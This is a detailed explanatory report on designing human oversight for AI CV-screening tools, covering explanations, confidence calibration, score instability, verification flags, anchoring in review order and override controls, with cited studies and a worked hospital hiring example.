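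The bars made people about a third of a point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the advice was wrong. Cecil and colleagues suggest that people may have spotted the mistake more easily and felt surer about overruling the advice. But they didn't overrule it significantly more often, so the extra confidence was largely unjustified.

The participants in these three experiments were students, some with HR experience. In a separate experiment without explanations, 242 HR employees were right 71.4% of the time with correct advice and 55.9% with wrong advice, so professional experience didn't obviously protect them from wrong advice. HR employees might still use explanations better than the students did. The bars also resemble the hospital's requirement rows without the evidence passages, and the experiments didn't test bars that linked to the relevant words in the CV.

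An older experiment shows how loosely researchers can use the word "explanation". In *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* (Hofeditz et al., 2022), 194 people, two-thirds of them students, chose between pairs of candidates with equal total ratings. The AI was simulated. The "explanation" that some participants read was a general description of it, which emphasised diversity, objective criteria and characteristics chosen by experts.

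The description made participants more responsive to the AI's recommendations of candidates classed as being of a foreign race. Without the description, participants chose an average of 2.11 of three such candidates when there were no recommendations and 1.98 when the AI recommended them. With the description, they chose 1.81 and 2.43. The researchers found no such effect for older or female candidates. Since there was no working AI, the description could not reveal how anyone's score came about and was closer to a reassurance about the product.

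False explanations can also do damage when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment outside hiring with 160 people, found that participants given incorrect explanations did worse when they later performed the task alone. A recruiter who reads a false reason for a sensible rejection might similarly learn a bad rule and apply it to the next vacancy.

### The case for showing reasons

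The best argument for explanations is that they can expose a faulty criterion. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites an Amazon résumé-ranking model, reported in 2018, that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A reviewer who saw that word near the top of a faithful list of important features would know immediately that something was wrong, even without knowing how the model worked. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's "limited leadership experience" would hide the same fault.

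This kind of fault is usually easier to find across many applications than in one. A point lost for the word "women's" might look like noise until the same word appears in 50 breakdowns. It makes sense for the hospital to give whoever audits the system the full list of features and weights, and the reviewer only the two or three effects that changed this applicant's score most.

According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a literature review, recruiters want the reasons for a decision, an explanation of the candidate's scores and examples of similar recruitments at the organisation, which could help them notice bias. But if nearly all past hires were men, the examples could also make a bias look normal. People can also welcome an explanation that leaves them with a poorer understanding, as Kalff and Simbeck's results show. Recruiters' demand for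 explanations is therefore weak evidence that explanations improve oversight.

Applicants also have reason to want an explanation, since they can't contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, surveyed recent applicants and found that they were frustrated by generic feedback, felt that employers owed them an explanation, and wanted to know why they had failed and how to improve. If the hospital told the biology graduate that she had lost most of her points on patient records, she would be better placed than anyone to notice the mistake and could point to her four years in the audit office.

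A counterfactual seems a good way to explain how to improve, even if it confuses some HR managers. But the hospital should word it as a statement about this vacancy. It can tell the statistics graduate that she lost the most points for her limited SQL. It shouldn't promise that two more years of SQL will get her an interview, because the fortieth applicant next time may score 0.85.

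## Showing uncertainty and flagging claims to verify

The hospital's screen shows the biology graduate's score as 0.64 without indicating how uncertain it is. A reviewer has three reasons to doubt the score, and each needs a different check.

| Doubt | At the hospital | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score stable? | Would she get 0.64 again tomorrow? | Scoring the same application several times |
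| Does it predict suitability? | Do analysts who scored 0.80 do better work than those who scored 0.64? | Comparing scores with later performance, including that of some low scorers |
| Is her claim true? | Did she work in the audit office from 2021 to 2025? | A source other than the applicant |

A good answer to one question doesn't imply a good answer to the others. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine language models assessed completed questionnaires in the role of an HR manager. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat rated every candidate "Strongly Recommend". Those ratings are perfectly consistent, but they don't help anyone choose between candidates. A score can also be stable and predict performance well on average, yet be based on a degree the applicant never earned.

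An uncertainty display, which shows how much a score or rank could change or be wrong, can address the first two doubts. The third needs a verification flag, which marks a claim as unconfirmed, contradicted or needing a person to check it.

### What a model's stated confidence is worth

The easiest way to show uncertainty is to prompt the language model for a confidence level and display it. But "90% confident" could refer to any of the three doubts, or only to whether the model read the CV correctly. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the number is just more generated text, because a model learns how people express confidence and not how often they are right.

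*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, but confidence didn't fall enough as questions got harder. On the easiest level of one test, stated confidence was 80.5% and accuracy was 92.0%, but the models shifted towards overconfidence on the harder levels. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report that stated confidence tends to be high when models are wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs a warning.

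A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the judgements labelled 90%, nine in ten should be correct. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that says 90% scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so lower is better.

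ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, calculations and facts that nobody could look up. Guessing at random among four answers and admitting it, by stating 25%, would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Within each generation, the larger model did better than the smaller one. A vendor that scores thousands of CVs has an obvious reason to pick the smaller one.

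The researchers also conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the two models they compare have the same published score, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. None of these tests involved hiring.

An employer can calibrate the model's confidence itself, using cases it has set aside. Suppose two people at the hospital check 100 requirement judgements that the model labelled 90% certain, and 72 turn out to be right. The screen should then show 72% for such judgements. This calibrates only the model's reading of CVs. Calibrating its predictions of suitability would require knowing how applicants perform in the job, and the hospital never learns this about the people it rejects. With calibration, a reviewer could at best learn how often diploma claims are false, but not which diplomas are forged.

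### Identical CVs with different scores

Scoring the same CV again is a more direct test of stability. Privacy International, a campaign group, did this in January and February 2026 after signing up as an employer for free trials of two recruiting platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It published the results in *Humanless Resources?* in July.

Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how the group used its old job adverts to create ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members each wrote a short, truthful CV for one of the roles. The group first submitted ten copies of each CV, one per listing, and then submitted all ten to a single listing. Finally, the staff repeated the first step with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the advert and their real work history.

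| Platform | CV and role | Scores for identical applications |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria | Own CV, legal officer | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria | Own CV, technologist | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 |
| Manatal | Own CV, technologist | 28% for eight copies, something else for two |
| Manatal | ChatGPT CV, technologist | As low as 55% and as high as 78% |

A reviewer who sees a score of 5.5 cannot know that the same CV could have scored 7.23. With a pass mark of 6, chance alone would decide whether this applicant went forward. Privacy International set such a pass mark on Talenteria in a second round of tests and found that the automatic sorting was also erratic. Two copies of the technologist CV that scored 2.83 went to the reject folder while others with the same score did not, and a legal officer CV that scored 7 was not placed in any folder.

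The tests also give reason to doubt what the scores measure. On both platforms, the ChatGPT CVs tended to score higher, even though one of them had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in place of the education details. Privacy International's most striking figure, 3.67 points on Talenteria, is the gap between the best ChatGPT score and the worst score for a staff member's own CV, so it overstates the usual difference.

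Talenteria (2026) replied that CVs tailored to an advert contain more matching terms, that some variability is to be expected, and that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family and changed its scoring. Manatal did not reply. The comparison with human reviewers is fair, but an employer can see when two reviewers disagree. If a platform scores each CV only once, the employer can't see whether a second run would give a different score.

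Tests using two people's CVs, with ten copies per test, are too small to establish how much scores vary for a typical applicant. Some of the spread may come from the platform reading each copy of the advert separately, although Talenteria's scores still varied when all ten copies of a CV were submitted to one listing. Other systems' scores vary less. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), AI models rated each résumé three times. Agreement between runs was good or excellent for most models and poor for two, and the order of the candidates was sometimes more stable than their scores.

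Changing the model can also change the results. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* looked for the score out of 100 that best separated each model's own yes and no decisions. This cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two models, so a score of 60 would mean "shortlist" from the first two and "reject" from the others. Talenteria says it releases a new version about once a month. If the model changes while a vacancy is open, the hospital should either rescore every candidate or finish with the old version.

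### Expected rank and entropy

If the hospital scores every application several times, it can show how much each applicant's rank moves. A person's rank in one run is one plus the number of people who score higher. For each other applicant, count 1 if they score higher and 0 if they don't. Over many runs, the average of these ones and zeros is the probability that this applicant scores higher. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and ignoring ties,

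expected rank = 1 + Σ P(applicant j scores higher)

where the sum runs over all other applicants j.

Take three people at the hospital. The fortieth applicant always scores 0.80. The statistics graduate usually scores 0.67, but in 20% of runs the software treats her short SQL course more generously and gives her 0.81. The biology graduate scores 0.85 in the half of runs in which the software connects "admissions database" with "patient records", and 0.64 in the other half. If the two graduates' scores vary independently, the expected ranks are:

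- Fortieth applicant: 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.7
- Biology graduate: 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0
- Statistics graduate: 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3

The biology graduate comes last in half of the runs, so a hospital that scores everyone once could easily see her ranked last. Her expected rank is still better than the statistics graduate's.

Entropy measures how widely a person's chances are spread over the possible ranks:

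entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each rank. It is 0 bits for someone who always has the same rank, and 1.58 bits for someone equally likely to come first, second or third.

| | First | Second | Third | Expected rank | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortieth applicant | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.7 | 1.36 bits |
| Biology graduate | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 bit |
| Statistics graduate | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.3 | 1.36 bits |

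The biology graduate's rank has the lowest entropy, although she swings between first and last place, because entropy doesn't account for the distance between ranks. Variance does, and hers is 1.0, compared with 0.41 for each of the others. Expected rank also has a limitation, since it doesn't show how often a candidate comes first. If there were only one interview place, she would win it in half of the runs, more often than anyone else, yet her expected rank is second.

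For an applicant near a cutoff, the most useful number to show is probably the share of runs in which they rank above it. "In the top 40 in 5 of 10 runs" is also easier to understand than "entropy: 1 bit". Ten runs give only a rough estimate, because an applicant whose true share is half could easily rank above the cutoff in two to eight of them.

Repeated runs also can't reveal a mistake that the software makes every time, or one that depends on who else applied. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between candidates with different strengths, such as two nurses. The models usually became more likely to choose one of the two when a third candidate was added who was slightly worse than that person in every respect. These are old models, but a hospital that reran its list with the same applicants would not notice this effect in a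 newer model either.

### The Humble AI prototype

*Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with these measures, built for a widely used hiring platform. Developers using the "humble AI" approach design for the possibility that the system is wrong about people, especially those with unusual backgrounds.

The prototype can work with a scoring model without access to its internals. It hides random parts of a candidate's profile, scores what is left, and repeats this to get a range of scores for that candidate. It then draws one of these scores at random for each candidate, ranks the candidates by score, and repeats this many times to estimate the probability of each rank.

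Recruiters first see an ordinary ranked list. A toggle switches on the humble version, which sorts the main table by expected rank and lists high-entropy candidates in a second table. The recruiter can adjust the proportion of high-entropy candidates shown.

The researchers ran it on real job specifications and anonymised profiles, with 1,000 candidates per job and room to show 50. For 16 listings, they report how similar the ordinary and humble selections were, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The median was about 0.15, so if the measure compares the two groups of 50, they typically shared about 13 people. The similarity was 0.70 for a pharmaceutical warehouse job and zero for a business development manager job.

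Nair and colleagues take this as support for caution about AI rankings. It shows that the list depends heavily on the method, but not that the humble list is better. A score should fall when someone's only relevant job is hidden, so hiding parts of a profile isn't the same as measuring a model's uncertainty. The method may therefore count against people like the biology graduate, whose only relevant evidence is one line about the audit office, and favour those who mention their skills repeatedly.

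They also ran simulations in which they added random noise to each candidate's true score and compared the resulting lists with the true ranking over 30 trials. Sorting by average rank came much closer to the true ranking than sorting by a single score. This is almost guaranteed, since errors that are as often too high as too low cancel out when averaged. The researchers mention unconventional backgrounds and the way people describe their expertise as sources of noise, but these may shift a candidate's score in the same direction every time. If the software misses "admissions database" in every run, the average will be wrong too.

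The researchers presented the prototype at a half-day workshop to 30 people, including recruiters, HR professionals and policymakers, who then discussed it. The participants were receptive to the idea, but recruiters have little time for detailed reviews, and the group thought the tool would probably require training. No recruiter has tested the prototype by using it to make hiring decisions.

The best objection to the two tables came from a participant who said that a separate list of uncertain cases could lead reviewers to blame the candidates for the model's uncertainty. The researchers are considering mixing the two groups into a single list. The wording matters for the same reason, since "Uncertain candidate" sounds like a fault in the person, whereas "The software scores this application inconsistently" makes it clear that the problem is with the software.

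### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Software can also use uncertainty to decide which files to leave to a reviewer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends judging such a system by its coverage (the share of cases it handles itself) and the average harm from its mistakes in those cases.

Suppose the hospital's software would misjudge 40 of the 400 applicants if it handled them all, an error rate of 10%. If it leaves the 100 least certain cases to the reviewer and misjudges 12 of the other 300, its coverage is 75% and its error rate is 4%. But the reviewer then has four hours for 100 files, or 2.4 minutes each, which is why the review says employers should report reviewing time alongside the error rate.

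The hospital shouldn't rely on the language model to leave decisions to a person, because Castleman and colleagues found that models do not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. A rule based on repeated scores is easier to check, such as having a person review everyone who crosses the cutoff in some runs but not others. It would still miss applicants whom the software consistently underrates.

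### Confirmed, contradicted and unconfirmed claims

Scoring a CV repeatedly can't show whether it is true. A screen needs three labels for the claims in a CV. A claim is confirmed when a source other than the applicant supports it, and contradicted when a source that should know conflicts with it. It is unconfirmed when nobody has checked it or the check found nothing either way. An unconfirmed claim differs from a requirement marked "not found" because the applicant has made the claim.

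Most applicants' claims will be unconfirmed at the screening stage, so the label for an unconfirmed claim should be neutral. Each flag should also show which check produced it, because different kinds of checks can fail in different ways.

| Claim | Source of the check | What could go wrong | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics degree | The university's register | She graduated under another name | HR officer, using her certificate |
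| Four years in the audit office | The former employer | The clinic has merged and lost its records | HR officer, after asking her |
| Good SQL | A short work test | The test covers a different type of database | Manager of the analytics team |
| Dates that differ between CV and form | The two documents | She made a typing error | The applicant |

The software can do the searching, but a person should decide whether a contradiction is real.

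### When a doubt becomes a deduction

Some systems turn the result of a check directly into points. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov, 2025) describes a set of AI agents that read an applicant's documents, look for the applicant on LinkedIn, GitHub, Instagram, Telegram and other sites, and compare what they find with the CV. When a match is very uncertain, the agents request confirmation that the account belongs to the applicant.

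Another agent looks for negative indicators, including inconsistent dates, long employment gaps, signs of AI-generated text and a lack of publicly available supporting evidence. The system combines these into a risk penalty and computes

total = β × technical fit + (1 − β) × culture fit − risk

where every quantity on the right runs from 0 to 1 and β sets the balance between the two kinds of fit. With β at 0.7, an applicant with 0.9 for technical fit and 0.6 for culture fit would get 0.81. If a risk penalty of 0.15 brings her down to 0.66, she falls behind somebody with a technical fit of only 0.75, the same culture fit and no penalty, who gets 0.705.

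The penalty treats missing evidence as bad evidence. A hospital analyst may have no public work because patient data are confidential, and a parent may keep their accounts private. The penalty is also weighted so heavily that a risk of 1 would cancel a perfect score for both kinds of fit, even though Filatova and colleagues say they use public data primarily to verify claims and not to drive the main scoring.

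The system's report explains every deduction, and the recruiter can verify claims and ask for more candidates. But the system first forwards only the ten highest scorers. If the penalty pushes someone into eleventh place, the recruiter may never open her report and see the deduction.

The researchers tested the system on 64 applicants for a software engineering job. It recommended 16 of the 21 people whom an experienced recruiter would have advanced, and rejected 41 of the other 43. A less experienced recruiter recommended 14 of the 21 and rejected 40 of the 43. The paper concludes that the system outperforms a professional recruiter, but that can only be true of time and cost, because accuracy was measured against the professional's own decisions. The researchers also didn't test whether the penalised claims were false or how the penalties affected the ranking.

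It would be safer to leave the score unchanged and put the flag beside the claim. The reviewer could then see that an applicant meets the requirements on paper but that one fact still needs checking.

### Six true cases among 26 flags

Even a fairly accurate flag will mostly mark honest people if few applicants lie. Suppose 8 of the hospital's 400 applicants claim a false credential. A flag that catches 75% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the others will mark 6 applicants with false credentials and about 20 honest ones.

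| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False credential | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Genuine credential | 20 | 372 | 392 |
| Total | 26 | 374 | 400 |

Only about 23% of the flagged people have a false credential. If the hospital rejected all 26 flagged applicants, it would turn away about 20 honest people to stop six dishonest ones, and two more dishonest applicants would still get through. Around three of the 20 honest applicants would be suitable for the job, assuming false alarms are unrelated to suitability.

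Catching more liars would barely improve these odds. If the flag caught all eight, 29% of the flagged people would have a false credential. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise the share to about 60%, because only four honest people would be flagged.

More honest applicants are flagged when a screen combines several checks. If it runs five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 23% of honest applicants will have at least one flag. That is 89 people at the hospital. A reviewer who keeps finding innocent explanations will probably start dismissing flags without looking (alert fatigue) or counting them against applicants without investigating. The hospital can reduce the load by flagging only contradictions that affect an essential requirement, and it can leave routine checks of degrees and past employers until it has a few finalists.

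Flags for AI-written text are especially hard to justify, because detectors rely only on wording and many people write CVs in stock phrases. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Filatova and colleagues list AI-generated text as a negative indicator but give no error rate for detecting it.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a CV's claims are true. The ChatGPT CVs in Privacy International's tests used the staff members' real work history, and a person can invent a degree without AI. If 200 of the hospital's 400 applicants used ChatGPT to polish their CVs, flagging them all would barely help find the eight false credentials. An applicant who wrote her own CV also has no certificate to prove it.

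### The applicant's chance to reply

Applicants can respond to a flag only if they know about it. The ICO found that employers often gave candidates only general information about their screening tools. Privacy International found nothing on Manatal's or Talenteria's websites about how candidates could challenge a score.

Job seekers are suing Eightfold AI in California, according to CNews' *Нейросети вносят людей в «черные списки»* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The company's software rates candidates from 0 to 5, and the plaintiffs claim that it rejects people without letting them see or dispute their results. The woman who started the case has almost 20 years' experience in product management and says she applied for thousands of jobs without getting an interview. Eightfold calls the claims baseless, and the reported allegations don't show that her scores were wrong.

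In the UK, people already have the right to human review of a solely automated decision and the right to challenge it. In *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026), Tech Times interprets the regulator's draft guidance as a signal that hiring tools must show uncertainty estimates.

A useful message to an applicant includes the unverified claim, the source that was checked, and a specific request. A hospital might write, "The university found no degree under your name. Have you used another name, or can you send us your certificate?" An honest applicant can clear up the problem more easily after reading this than after reading "We could not verify your application." The application should keep its place until the deadline for replying.

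Sending 26 such messages is manageable, and reading the replies would take a little over two hours at five minutes each. The reviewer who chooses the interviewees doesn't need to see any of this. If an HR officer handles the replies and passes on only the contradictions that remain, about 20 honest applicants won't have to compete under suspicion.

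## Review steps, overrides and the legal duty of oversight

The hospital's reviewer now has evidence, explanations and flags on her screen. The hospital still has to decide when to show her the system's recommendation and what she can do if she disagrees with it.

### Three orders of review

The interface can show the AI's assessment before the reviewer reads the file, after she has recorded her own judgement, or only when she asks for it. The timing matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one sees. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.64 before she opens the biology graduate's CV will probably read it as a weak candidate's CV.

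| Order | Anchoring | Effort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's view first | Strongest | Low, because she can agree without forming a view | Shortest |
| Reviewer's judgement first | Weaker, though she may become attached to her own first answer | High, because she decides every case unaided | Longest, because she decides and then compares |
| AI's view on request | Depends on how early and how often she asks | High until she asks | In between |

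Suppose the reviewer judges the 40 files in the top group before seeing the system's assessment. She takes 30 seconds per file to record her judgement, and three minutes to review each of the ten files where it differs from the system's assessment. These steps take 50 minutes, which cuts her reading time from six minutes per file to 4 minutes 45 seconds. The extra time is reasonable if the comparison catches mistakes. She can't do the same for all 400 applicants, because she has only 36 seconds for each.

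Hiding the recommendation achieves little if she knows that every file comes from the top group, which is another reason to mix in a sample from below the cutoff. She should first judge each requirement separately, so that the screen can show only the rows where her assessment differs from the software's. For the biology graduate, it would show only the patient records row.

If the AI's view appears only when the reviewer clicks a button, a reviewer in a hurry may click it before reading anything, and the design then works like the first one. The screen could keep the button inactive until she has marked at least one requirement.

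Recruiters at Jobindex see the AI's list of 100 candidates first, but they can skip it and search for themselves. Kaya and Bogers compared 37,070 jobs in which recruiters checked the list with 21,695 in which they skipped it. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when they checked it. Among the candidates whom recruiters found through their own searches after checking the list, the ratio was 0.88. Contacting the AI's top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of about 0.70.

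Seeing the AI's list first therefore didn't stop recruiters from improving on its gender balance. But recruiters chose which lists to skip, often because of a job's difficulty or industry, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may be due to the jobs rather than the order of review. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the contacted candidates were suitable.

### Judgement-first tests outside hiring

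Two controlled studies, one in nutrition and one in veterinary medicine, tested when to show people an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a nutrition task with AI suggestions. Participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, ask for it, or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

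*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Judging first can therefore reduce overreliance on the AI but increase underreliance. If the same happens in hiring, having reviewers judge first will help only where they are right more often than the software when the two disagree.

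### When better AI makes recruiters work less

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested people's maths, so he could mark every decision as right or wrong.

The recruiters were randomly assigned a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on four applications without AI and eight with their assigned AI, if any, receiving feedback each time, and then judged the 32 that counted. The table's figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus the estimated effect of that AI.

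| AI | Recruiters' correct decisions | Same decision as the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

This experiment doesn't prove that better AI leads to worse hiring decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point difference between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI came out ahead only on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, by about 0.2 points (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). There is much clearer evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application, by 11 seconds, although they didn't open significantly more sections of it.

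The 53% is also odd. Combined with 75.4% accuracy, it would mean recruiters overruled nearly all of the weaker AI's mistakes and almost a third of its correct recommendations. People who are right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to do that.

Dell’Acqua explains the drop in effort with a model. If half of the applicants are suitable, a recruiter who sees a signal s between 0 and 1 from an AI with precision a should believe that the applicant is suitable with probability

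P = sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)

The effort of checking the application is C, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. Checking is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose C is 0.2 and the signal is 0.7. With a precision of 2, P is 0.70, so she checks. With a precision of 3, P is about 0.84, so she accepts the recommendation without checking and is wrong about 16% of the time.

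The model assumes that a recruiter who checks is always right, which is why the weaker AI can produce better decisions. That assumption is far from true for this task, because the recruiters without AI were wrong 28% of the time. It would have been sensible for them to rely more on the 85% accurate AI.

The better AI would have got 85 in 100 decisions right by itself, but with recruiters in charge the figure fell to about 74. The recruiters must have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones per 100 decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That advice depends on knowing how accurate the AI is, and an employer doesn't know this if it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

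Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. The better one was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". The praise may have relaxed recruiters more than the number did. A vendor could instead list particular weaknesses on the screen, such as two-column CVs or job titles from other sectors, so that reviewers know where to look.

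The evidence that better AI is especially bad for experienced recruiters is also weak. Compared with no AI, the 85% AI raised accuracy by 1.0 point among experienced recruiters and 2.5 points among the others. The standard errors were 1.7 and 3.8 points, so the two groups may not differ.

### Overseeing fair and discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 706 from HR and the rest from banking, to test whether they would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

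First, 528 members of the public added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. For the banking half of the study, they played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The researchers trained models on the results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

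Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with no AI, the fair AI or the generic AI. The screen showed plus and minus signs for each characteristic and an overall grade. HR participants earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory generic AI. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

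The Commission's two summaries of the study sound contradictory but can both be true, because the AI's influence was weak. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) said that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. They earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by following either AI completely. This weak influence still reversed the direction of gender discrimination. The influence was much stronger in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, where the candidates were about equally good.

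Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, and overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences had the same effect on choices with either AI as without one.

The study measures discrimination and can't show how often reviewers reject suitable people. The pay scheme also rewarded people for following the discriminatory AI, so some may have knowingly put earnings first. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted feedback on their decisions and clearer guidance on when to override, neither of which an employer provides by telling reviewers to "use your judgement".

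### Five controls

A reviewer who finds a mistake needs a control that can correct it. If the only options are "advance" and "reject", the reviewer can advance the biology graduate but can't correct the entry that counted against her.

| Control | What it should do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advance or reject against the recommendation | Change the applicant's status and keep it when the system rescores | The next update reverses her decision |
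| Correct an extracted fact | Replace the wrong entry, link it to the application and rescore | The same fault remains in other files |
| Change a criterion and rerank | Apply the new wording or weight to everyone and preview the effect | She adjusts it until a favourite gets through |
| Ask for a second reviewer | Send the file without the first reviewer's verdict | The second person just confirms the first |
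| Stop the system | Halt scoring and hold every unsent rejection | Applications pile up and nobody reads them |

If the reviewer corrects the biology graduate's entry for patient records, the graduate enters the top 40 and the person who was fortieth drops to forty-first without anyone having judged him. The screen should show this, and the hospital should keep his file open. The screen should also offer to search the other 399 applications for "admissions database", since other applicants may have lost points over the same phrase.

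Changing a criterion has wider effects. The statistics graduate with little SQL scored 0.67. If the reviewer changed the weights to 0.4 for experience, 0.2 for SQL and 0.4 for patient records, that score would become

0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.81

The same change would cut the biology graduate's uncorrected score from 0.64 to 0.52. A reviewer who likes the statistics graduate could convince herself that SQL had always mattered less. The preview should therefore show how many people would cross the cutoff but hide their names until she gives a reason and confirms the change.

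A second reviewer is most useful when the first is unsure or wants to reject someone who narrowly misses a requirement. If the second reviewer sees the first verdict, anchoring starts again. The hospital must also set aside time for second reviews, or the files will sit in a queue.

The stop control should apply to a single vacancy. A reviewer who finds that the software has misread every two-column CV can then use it without shutting down hiring across the hospital. After the stop, new applications can appear in date order. Rejection emails need a delay of perhaps a day, because stopping the software doesn't help applicants who have already received one.

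Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest checking overrides for bias, since a reviewer can use them to correct the software or to favour candidates like herself.

### Clicks, bulk rejection and time targets

Small differences in effort can make these controls useless in practice. Suppose that accepting a rejection takes one click, while reversing it takes two minutes because the reviewer must write a reason, choose a category from a menu and get a manager's approval. Twenty overrides would use 40 of her 240 minutes, which would give her a reason to override only the most obvious mistakes. This is an inference from the time required, not a finding from a hiring experiment.

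The hospital could make the two choices equally easy by asking for a similarly short reason for each. If the reviewer has already changed the "patient records" criterion from "not found" to "met", the software can enter that change as her reason. The software should not preselect either button.

Bulk rejection creates a bigger gap. A reviewer could reject all 360 applicants below the cutoff in a few seconds, and the system would record 360 human decisions. Before she confirms, the screen should show her how many of these files nobody has opened. It could also withhold the bulk button until she has read a random sample. Bulk action is easier to defend when it applies a fixed rule that she can verify, such as rejecting applicants who lack a licence that the law requires for the job.

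A target of 100 files an hour allows 36 seconds per file, including the time to make any override. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time per job in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain some of the monthly variation in the gender balance, though they did not test it. Targets for agreement with the AI would be worse, because they would reward reviewers for not finding mistakes.

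Reading all 400 applications at three minutes each takes 20 hours, five times as long as the hospital has given its reviewer. The hospital can add reviewers or accept that some applications will go unread, but it shouldn't describe those applications as reviewed.

### What exam graders wanted from an oversight screen

Heavy workloads also affect how people understand their role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports four workshops in which 12 psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded exam answers. They had 20 minutes to check 82 grades, or about 15 seconds for each.

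Most participants began by regrading everything themselves and comparing the results. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. They later suggested focusing on answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers and students who might unfairly fail. They also wanted to see the AI's confidence levels so that they could start with the answers that most needed their review.

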